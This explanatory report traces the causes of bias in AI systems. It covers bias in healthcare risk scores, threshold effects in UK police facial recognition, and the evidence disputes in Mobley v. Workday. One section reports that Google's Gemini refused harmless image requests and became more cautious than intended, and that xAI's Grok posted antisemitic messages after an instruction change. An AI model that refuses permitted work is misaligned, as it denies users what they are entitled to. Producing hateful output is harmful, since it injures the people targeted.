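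### A checklist of rival causes

| Possible cause | Test that separates it from the data | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Target label (what the model learns to predict) | Retrain on the same people and inputs with another label | The gap changes although the people and inputs are the same |
| Features (the inputs) | Retrain without the suspect input | The gap shrinks |
| Threshold | Apply several cut-offs to the saved scores | The gap changes with the cut-off |
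| System prompt | Run the same model with and without the instructions | The gap appears only with them |
| Post-training | Test the versions saved before and after each stage | The gap appears or grows between two stages |
| Customer settings | Run one customer's cases under another's settings | The gap depends on the settings, not on whose cases they are |
| Human users | Compare the system's outputs with the final decisions | The outputs are alike across groups but the decisions aren't |
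| Changed population | Run the current system on last year's cases | Last year's cases show no gap |
| Random seed | Train several times, changing only the seed | The gap varies widely from one seed to the next |

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work. An investigator can check the effects of the threshold and the human users from logs alone. Testing prompts, settings and populations requires a working copy of the system, and testing labels, features and seeds requires retraining. An investigator who starts with the training data could spend months on a gap that began when a customer changed the threshold.

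Testing a model by removing a single input can mislead. If a developer drops graduation year from a hiring model, the model may use career length as a proxy for age instead. The gap between older and younger applicants then stays the same, and the developer may wrongly conclude that graduation year never mattered. It is safer to remove graduation year together with every other input that reveals age.

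Recruiters' decisions are also hard to separate from the software's, because recruiters see its scores. A deployer can test the scores' effect by hiding them for a random half of applications. If the gap in interviews is the same in both halves, the scores probably aren't producing it. Comparing customers who switched a feature on with those who left it off gives weaker evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways. That comparison may become possible in *Mobley v. Workday*.

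### A label that measured cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen label comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered those in the top 3% for a programme with extra nursing and appointments.

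Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses (about 4.8 each, compared with 3.8). The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted the cost of a patient's future care, which the developer had used as a substitute for medical need. It didn't use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore rated them as healthier than they were.

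To test whether the label was responsible, the team trained new models on the same patients and inputs and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% in the model that predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

The developer then repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

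A removal test could easily have missed this cause, because the fault wasn't confined to the records of one hospital or one year. Checking the records for mistakes wouldn't have helped either, since the costs were accurate. A developer accused of using biased data could truthfully reply that its data were correct, but it would still have to explain why it chose to predict cost.

The test worked because the hospital also had records of patients' illnesses, which measured need more directly. An employer with only managers' ratings may have no better label to try.

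### The threshold in UK police facial recognition

UK police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with a database of about 19 million custody photographs. The software scores how alike two faces are and can return only the photographs that score above a threshold. If the unknown person isn't in the database, any photograph the software returns is a false match, and an innocent person may become a suspect.

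The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. It reused photographs of 401 people, from acting agencies and the police cadets, that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test another product. The laboratory searched for these people among about 180,000 pictures, mostly real custody photographs, chosen to include equal numbers from six groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. With no threshold, the correct person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

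The table gives the share of correct matches found at each threshold, and how often a search for someone outside the database returned a false match:

| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
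| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Asian people returned a false match 4.0% of the time. The false match rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, a difference of 10 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.70, it was five times as high, but the difference was 57 points. Lowering the threshold can therefore make the bias look smaller as a ratio while exposing far more Black women to false matches.

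At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches in the test, but its rate of correct matches still differed by race. Among those in the database, it identified 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. This difference matters less to an innocent person in the database than false matches do, but it could matter to a victim whose attacker the police fail to identify.

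These comparisons show that the threshold affects the disparity, because the software and pictures were the same at each setting. They don't explain why the software rates different Black women's faces as so similar. The cause may be the pictures Cognitec used to train the model, but the laboratory tested only the finished product.

The software version may also matter. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the current version was 5.9, and Cognitec said that upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. Running both versions on the same pictures would test this claim. But the comparison wouldn't show which change had helped, because a new version can combine new training data with a new design, and Cognitec had also replaced the face detector.

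### Why police reversed the higher threshold

The Home Office, the interior ministry that provides the system, received the first findings in March 2024. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that the department discussed the risks with policing experts and that ministers learned of the bias in October 2024. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, heard about the bias only in the week before the results became public in December 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

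Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to internal documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

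The fall from 56% to 14% includes both correct and false possible matches, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 kept more than nine in ten correct matches. If real searches worked the same way, most of the lost results were false. But the laboratory used clear pictures, and a blurred CCTV image of the right person may score much lower. To count the useful leads lost at the higher threshold, the police would need to know which earlier matches investigators had confirmed.

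The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that, at the operational setting, the software returns a correct match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The department also says that the software is more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". That phrase understates the problem if those circumstances include the threshold the police use every day. The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives each search more chances to find a false match.

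### Who the police search for, and what officers do with a match

The mix of people the police search for also affects who appears in false matches. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory adjusted the mix to resemble arrest records, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

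The change in population altered the totals but did not remove the bias. White men made up about 69% of the arrests behind this calculation and Black women only 1%, so a police force could say truthfully that the software wrongly suggests more white men than Black women. But Black women's share of the false matches was about nine times their share of arrests, while white men's was less than half of theirs.

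Officers are supposed to catch false matches. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigator check every possible match by eye and look for other evidence before acting. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

An official inspection has since found weaknesses in these checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough other evidence. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Even if officers believe false matches equally often for every group, a group with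 more false matches will suffer more wrongful investigations. Police could check this by recording the result of every match by ethnicity, sex and age.

Police were probably still using a low threshold in the year to March 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports, citing the inspectors, that 74% of 291,341 searches returned at least one possible match, compared with the 14% police recorded under the stricter threshold.

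The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm. In December 2025 it said the algorithm could be used "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described it as "without bias" and said that forces could start using it in 2027. The earlier wording was better because it showed that the result depends on the settings. A difference that isn't statistically significant may also be real. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the old software returned false matches for 1.2% of Black women and no white women, but the laboratory considered the differences at that setting too small to assess.

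Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, raises the same question about settings. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, another test by the laboratory, tested the system at three operational thresholds and found no significant differences between groups at the two higher ones. Essex Police had paused its live cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) reports that two studies found no evidence of disproportionate false identifications, but both found disparities in how often the system recognised people correctly. A report that mentions only one kind of error could therefore mislead.

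### Instructions and tuning

Developers can also introduce a bias after training while trying to correct another. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew people of colour when users asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from making pictures of people and explained the errors in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

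In the post, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

The first explanation is plausible, since ordinary historical pictures would be unlikely to teach a model to draw Nazi-era soldiers that way. But "tuning" could mean further training, hidden instructions or both, and Google published no experiment that separates them, such as running the same requests with each part of the tuning switched off. The training data may still have contributed indirectly, because developers add this kind of correction when a model would otherwise draw mostly white people.

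xAI gave a more precise account when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X in July 2025. The company blamed a change to the instructions that Grok received before replying to posts, which had been live for about 16 hours. It said that the underlying language model was not responsible.

xAI said that it had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. This is stronger evidence than Google's, because the company tested individual instructions instead of relying only on the timing. Outsiders still had to take its word for the results.

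Even so, the finding doesn't rule out the training data as a cause. An instruction to match the tone of an extremist post can produce extremist text only if the model has learned how to write it, and another model might have refused. The model's training may therefore explain why such an ordinary-looking instruction had such a bad effect, even though the change explains why the messages appeared that week.

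### How much later training changes a bias

If a developer has kept copies of a model from each stage of training, called checkpoints, an investigator can run the same test on all of them. Yahia and colleagues did this with their 780 or more checkpoints and found that stereotypes appeared early and then changed little.

Their main tests use pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% is neutral. The team also tried a question-answering test, but the early checkpoints often couldn't give a valid answer, so the finding that bias appears early depends on the sentence pairs.

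The team measured the strength of a preference by averaging the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities. Post-training changed this figure only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For stereotypes about race, it fell slightly in all three models.

Yahia and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the models, using a method called activation patching:

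1. Run a sentence through the model and save its activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the model's preference.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the saved activations.
4. Measure how much of the original preference returns.

Write $D$ for the average preference for the stereotyped sentence in each run. The share that returns is

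$$\frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{noisy}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the activation restores the whole preference, and 0 means it restores none. The team then swapped activations between versions of the same model from before and after post-training. The swapped activations restored about as much of the preference as each version's own activations did. Post-training therefore seems to have left the internal basis of these stereotypes mostly intact.

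Other studies have found larger effects. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training more than doubled the odds that a model's story would be about a woman. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared models trained with and without human feedback. Feedback made the models describe African Americans much more favourably, but didn't clearly reduce their prejudice against texts written in African American English.

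These results can all be right, because post-training may change a model's explicit statements without removing what it learned earlier. An investigator should therefore test the behaviour the complaint is about.

Yahia and colleagues tested fairly small open models and measured stereotypes rather than decisions about people. A model that prefers a sentence calling Italians lazy won't necessarily give Italian applicants lower scores. The study is good evidence that pre-training matters, but it can't show which stage caused a disparity in a commercial hiring tool.

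### How much chance can change a bias

Yahia and colleagues used ten models with 410 million parameters each to study random seeds. On CrowS-Pairs, one of the two sets of sentence pairs, the models' overall scores differed by up to 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points.

Part of the reason is that the physical-appearance category has only 72 pairs, so a difference of 14 pairs amounts to 19.44 points. Differences due to chance can look large in a category this small.

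Choosing a seed that scores well wouldn't reliably remove the bias. The seeds with the most neutral scores on CrowS-Pairs weren't the most neutral on StereoSet, and the seeds' ranking kept changing during training.

The variation between seeds also helps in judging the effects of training data. The team trained 25 models with different data recipes, each with a billion parameters and only one seed per recipe. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

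Across the ten seeds, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the overall CrowS-Pairs score was 1.21 points. If the larger models vary by about the same amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma^2} = \sqrt{2}\times 1.21 \approx 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

About 95% of chance differences would then be smaller than 3.4 points. The rise of 3.70 is just outside that range, and the fall of 1.85 is well inside it. With 25 recipes to compare, one or two differences as large as 3.70 wouldn't be surprising even if the choice of recipe had no effect.

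The mixed results from removing Reddit text call for similar caution, as do those from removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. Removing FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. Some of these changes may be real, but distinguishing them from chance would require training each recipe with several random seeds. An investigator who can do only a few training runs would learn more by repeating one important comparison than by trying many recipes once each.

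### Why shares of blame need not add up

Even when an investigator tests every cause properly, the results may not divide the disparity into neat shares. Suppose a developer trained a hiring tool on biased ratings and an employer chose a strict cut-off. The investigator measures the gap in selection rates for all four combinations of ratings and cut-off, averaging over several seeds:

| | Strict cut-off | Lower cut-off |
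|---|---|---|
| Biased ratings | 12 points | 4 points |
| Corrected ratings | 3 points | 2 points |

Correcting the ratings alone removes 9 of the 12 points, or 75% of the gap. Lowering the cut-off alone removes 8 points, or 67%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, but making both changes removes only 10 points because their effects overlap. The employer can therefore cite a correct experiment to blame the ratings, and the developer can do the same to blame the cut-off.

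Averaging each change's effect over both possible orders makes the shares add up. Correcting the ratings removes 9 points if done first and 2 if done second, an average of 5.5. Lowering the cut-off removes 8 or 1, an average of 4.5. These averages, called Shapley values after the economist Lloyd Shapley, add up to the 10 points that the changes remove together. But the method weights both orders equally, and the data can't show that this is the right way to divide responsibility. A court may have good reason to divide it differently if the employer couldn't have known about the biased ratings.

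The police case has the same structure but involves more organisations. Cognitec built the software, and the police chiefs' council set the threshold. Jones (2025), in *Police*, describes the Home Office as the system's provider and police forces as its users. At a threshold of 0.90, the laboratory found no false matches for any group, so less biased software would have made no difference to false matches in that test. At 0.80, it could have made a large difference. How much of the disparity comes from the software therefore depends on the threshold.

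The answer also depends on whether the question concerns one particular model or the way its developer trains models in general. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the two when they trace behaviour to training examples. Data used late in training tend to have more influence, so an example's effect in the actual run can differ from its average effect across runs that order the data differently.

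Suppose a developer retrains a disputed hiring model with ten new random seeds, and only one of the new models shows the same gap. The data and design don't usually produce that gap, so the developer may have little reason to change them. But the model that rejected applicants did have the gap, and the developer could have found it by testing that model before selling it.

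## Using the evidence in court: Mobley v. Workday

In a US discrimination case, each side must prove particular points in a fixed order, so even a correct analysis of training data helps only if it bears on one of those points. *Mobley v. Workday* is one of the first major tests of AI hiring tools under federal discrimination law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. Nearly four years after Derek Mobley sued, the court has not decided whether Workday's tools are biased. Its rulings so far concern who can sue, whether a developer can be liable, and what evidence the plaintiffs can get.

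### The steps of a disparate-impact case

Under Title VII, a disparate-impact case has up to four steps:

| Step | Who must prove it | Records that can help |
|---|---|---|
| A specific employment practice | Plaintiff | Version and settings logs |
| A significant disparity that the practice causes | Plaintiff | Decision logs, and results with the tool on and off |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | Label definitions, and studies of whether scores predict good work |
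| A less discriminatory alternative exists and the employer refuses to adopt it | Plaintiff | Earlier versions, rejected designs and retraining experiments |

A plaintiff can get this far without seeing any training data, because the second step doesn't require identifying the data or design choice at fault.

Under Title VII, the plaintiff must challenge a specific practice, unless the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis. In that case, the plaintiff can challenge the whole process. Good design records can therefore make the plaintiff's task harder. If a developer can switch off each input and measure the effect, the plaintiff may have to name the input at fault.

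Provenance evidence matters most at the last two steps. If the tool learned from managers' ratings, for example, the employer needs evidence that the ratings reflect how well people work.

Suppose the tool has an impact ratio of 0.70, and the developer's files describe another version with a ratio of 0.88 that picked equally good workers. Those files would be strong evidence of an alternative. A removal test could provide similar evidence, but only if the expert checks how well the retrained model picks workers, because a smaller gap alone doesn't show that the model would meet the employer's needs.

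Age cases fall under a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which lets an employer defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier than proving business necessity, and the plaintiff can't defeat it just by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. This matters in Mobley's case because the age claim has advanced furthest.

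### How an allegation about training data helped the case survive

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday in February 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and that all of them had rejected him.

The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Mobley's own experience was not enough to show that a specific practice caused a broad disparity. The complaint also left unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging.

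In his amended complaint, Mobley described particular jobs, his qualifications and the times of his rejections. He also alleged that Workday's tools relied on biased training data. One product allegedly connected employers to algorithms trained only on a company's current employees, which could lead the algorithms to favour similar applicants. He cited research on biased algorithms and Amazon's abandoned CV tool.

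This time, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and considers only whether they make the claim plausible. Lin compared Mobley's rejections to one employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants who all shared his protected attributes.

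On causation, she relied partly on timing. Mobley had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that software had made the decision. The alleged bias in the training data gave her a reason to infer that the software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications.

This was enough to begin discovery, but it is weak evidence of bias. A simple rule, such as one requiring a licence, could also reject an applicant within an hour.

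The number of rejections is hard to interpret too. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had this chance of success, only one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. If each application had half this chance, about one in 50 would get none. The rejections are therefore surprising only if Mobley was roughly as strong a candidate as the average applicant, which he has alleged but not yet had to prove.

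Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. A bias test showing that Workday knew of a gap would not be enough to prove intent. Lin said Mobley could ask to restore these claims if discovery produced evidence of intent, such as an instruction to rank older people lower.

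### Why a developer can be liable

Workday argued that the discrimination laws don't cover it because it is a software vendor and its customers do the hiring. But Title VII, the ADEA and the federal disability law all define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a developer can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview.

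Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a company that makes spreadsheets. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job, because doing so would let employers avoid the law by automating their decisions.

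At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer unaware of the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if agents could not be liable, it appeared that nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

Her ruling did not make Workday liable for everything its customers do. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday is an "employment agency", because he had found the jobs himself. Whether Workday is in fact an agent also depends on evidence about how its tools work. If an employer chose every criterion and the software merely applied them, Workday would be much like the spreadsheet maker. Customer settings can therefore help show both what caused a disparity and who is responsible for it.

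### The age collective of May 2025

Four other people over forty joined Mobley, and in May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people who want to take part must opt in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged forty or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that:

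- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- Workday passed the result to the employer or automatically rejected the person.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the two sides to work out which labels count as a recommendation.

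Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features on or off and that the effects could vary between employers. Lin replied that the collective includes only people whose applications the AI had assessed, and that they all share the question of whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over forty, even if the size of the effect differs between employers. That answer may be harder to defend once there are figures, because pooling employers' data can create or hide a gap between age groups.

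Workday also argued that some members were not qualified for the jobs they wanted. Lin held that they could still join, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications may affect whether they can claim damages.

The standard at this stage is low, and the ruling's only immediate effect was that people could receive notice of the case. In July 2025 Lin added applicants assessed by features from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday objected that these features used different algorithms, but she left that for a later stage, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

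### Why private lawsuits continue without federal support

The EEOC supported Mobley with a brief in 2024, but the government's position has since changed. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its constitutional objection to the EEOC's hiring guidelines.

Federal agencies treat the office's opinions as binding, so the EEOC is unlikely to bring a case that contradicts this one. The opinion does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an agency can't repeal a statute by withdrawing its guidelines. People can still sue under Title VII after taking their complaint to the EEOC.

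A court could still agree with the constitutional objection. Justice Antonin Scalia set out a version of it in 2009, arguing that disparate-impact law pushes employers to make decisions based on race to even out their results. The objection has much less force against Mobley's age claim, because the US Constitution restricts government distinctions by age far less than those by race. The age and disability claims also rest on statutes other than Title VII.

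Workday has challenged the age claim on other grounds. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes a ruling of 6 March 2026 on whether the ADEA allows job applicants, as opposed to employees, to bring disparate-impact claims. Workday argued that Congress had considered but not passed an amendment saying that applicants could bring them. It also cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision that courts need not defer to agencies' interpretations of the law. Lin rejected both arguments, since the 2024 decision still allows a court to find an agency's interpretation persuasive.

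Bussing calls Workday's arguments weak, but federal appeals courts in two other regions have ruled that applicants can't bring such claims. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin refused in July 2026 to let Workday appeal immediately. The plaintiffs could therefore win at trial and still lose the age claim on appeal.

In the March ruling, the court also dismissed a disability claim from a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the plaintiff had not alleged that the tools could detect either condition. Mobley, by contrast, had alleged that some employers' personality tests could reveal depression or anxiety. A plaintiff who claims that a tool discriminates through a proxy therefore needs to explain how its inputs could contain information about the protected attribute.

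Plaintiffs can also sue under state law. In March, Lin dismissed the California claims of plaintiffs who lived elsewhere because they had not shown a connection to the state, but she let them try again. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June she found a sufficient connection because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools from California. Under this reasoning, where a developer builds its software may matter as much as where the applicant lives. The opinion on the EEOC's guidelines does not affect these state claims.

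Fisher Phillips expected few or no new disparate-impact cases from federal agencies and more private class actions. Private plaintiffs will need to obtain the evidence themselves, which has been difficult in Mobley's case.

### A year of delay over the evidence

The plaintiffs began asking for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data in 2025. They also requested the group labels for the data Workday had used to evaluate bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025). Testing for bias requires sorting people into groups somehow, so Workday may have inferred their groups or tested in another way, but its answer doesn't show which.

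Beeler asked both sides for further arguments about the remaining requests, but the plaintiffs' lawyers never filed theirs. Two days before their class-certification motion was due in January 2026, Lin criticised them in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). They had received a list of Workday's customers the previous October but had not demanded records from any of those customers. They also appeared not to have downloaded some of the documents Workday had produced. Lin questioned whether they could adequately represent what might be hundreds of millions of people.

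The lawyers asked the court to compel Workday to produce the records in April 2026. Beeler's order of 29 May decided four requests:

| Records | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-test data, code and results | Workday can withhold them | Attorney-client privilege |
| Customers' applicant data | Workday need not produce them | Workday does not control them |
| Workday's own workforce filings | Workday must produce them | They may show what it knew about disparities |
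| Applicants' names and other identifying details | No ruling needed | The plaintiffs had said they didn't need the names |

### Why Workday could keep its bias tests secret

Beeler found that the bias tests had some value as evidence, even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. The dispute was over attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made for legal advice.

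The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects communications but not the facts behind them, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Upjohn v. United States* in 1981. They said that involving a lawyer could not turn technical work into legal advice, since data scientists had written the testing code and regulations had dictated how the tests worked.

Workday relied on a sworn statement from one of its in-house lawyers. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the lawyer said that lawyers had chosen the data, that the tests were done for legal advice, and that Workday had never submitted the results to a regulator. Only people who needed the tests for that advice could see them.

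Beeler accepted this account, relying on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 case. In that case, the raw data were not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it were, because those choices could reveal the lawyer's thinking.

That distinction did not require Workday to hand over the historical data behind its tests, contrary to one trade report. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, sets out each part of the order, and the only records Workday had to produce were its workforce filings. The plaintiffs can still argue that raw applicant data is not privileged, but they have to get the data from someone who controls it.

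The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up any privilege in three ways:

- It had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet".
- It had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024.
- It had shown data from a 2023 test of Spotlight, one of the HiredScore features, to an outside auditor.

None of these arguments persuaded Beeler to order production. She held that the fact sheet did not waive privilege, because mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed was not enough. The complaint about missing audit data raises a separate problem, because a court can't order a company to produce data that no longer exist.

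The ruling makes the most sense for the lawyers' choice of data. It is harder to justify for a test result on its own, since an impact ratio reveals little about a lawyer's thinking. But a company that expects to have to give every bad result to an opponent has a reason not to test, so some protection may encourage honest testing.

Houston Harbaugh, whose newsletter advises lawyers who defend employers, warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it uses favourable tests to defend itself in court. Workday may therefore have to choose between keeping its tests secret and relying on them.

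Not every record involving AI and a lawyer is privileged. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts the ruling with one in a copyright case against OpenAI, where a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and answers because it was a business document. A developer who routinely runs bias tests to improve a product or comply with a law would have a weaker claim to privilege than Workday's.

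### Who controls the applicants' data

Workday stores its customers' applicant data on its own systems, but this does not mean it legally controls the data. Its contracts give customers ownership of their content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contracts also allow Workday to disclose the data when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet that condition.

Beeler disagreed. A party to a lawsuit must produce data that it has a legal right to obtain on demand, and the contracts gave Workday no such right. Customers could ask a court to stop Workday from disclosing their data.

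In the 2025 ruling on the collective, Lin had written that Workday would probably be able to access the data, partly because the contracts had an exception for court orders. But she was considering only how to notify possible members, and she did not decide what the exception meant. Her preliminary view did not entitle the plaintiffs to the data.

The plaintiffs can demand the records from Workday's customers instead, but an individual plaintiff would struggle to pursue hundreds of employers. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, while Workday referred them to the customers. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

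The workforce filings are a limited substitute. Workday uses its own AI tools to hire staff, so Beeler considered the filings relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. They include EEO-1 reports, in which large employers count their workers by job type, race and sex. These reports don't record age or count rejected applicants, so they offer little evidence for the age claim. Even a racial imbalance among Workday's staff could reflect who applied or what its recruiters decided, rather than bias in the AI tools.

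On 12 June the plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn the order. She told Workday to address whether it possessed the customers' data, but on 24 June she upheld Beeler's order, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law." A judge reviewing such an order looks for clear error and does not decide the question again. Other courts may find the decision persuasive, but it does not bind them.

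### The dispute over class certification

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. If she agrees, the case could cover applicants who never opted in. The proposed classes concern discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and that the AI may reproduce biases in those workforces. Workday denies this. The plaintiffs also point to rejections that came within hours, and say that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could reveal his race. They argue that many people have the same complaint because the screening is automated.

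Lin's earlier rulings support part of this argument. In 2025 she quoted a Supreme Court example in which every applicant harmed by the same biased test could sue together. If Workday's recommendation system works like such a test, one set of statistics could show a disparity for all the applicants in the case.

Workday opposed the class on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Its arguments appear in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026), and the court has not yet ruled on them. The plaintiffs have answers to several, some of which come from Lin's own rulings:

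| Workday's argument | What the plaintiffs can say | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data | All three influence who gets considered, and each could have a disparate impact | Separate results for each feature |
| Recruiters decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine each job | A tool can take part in a decision without making the final choice | How often recruiters advance people with each score |
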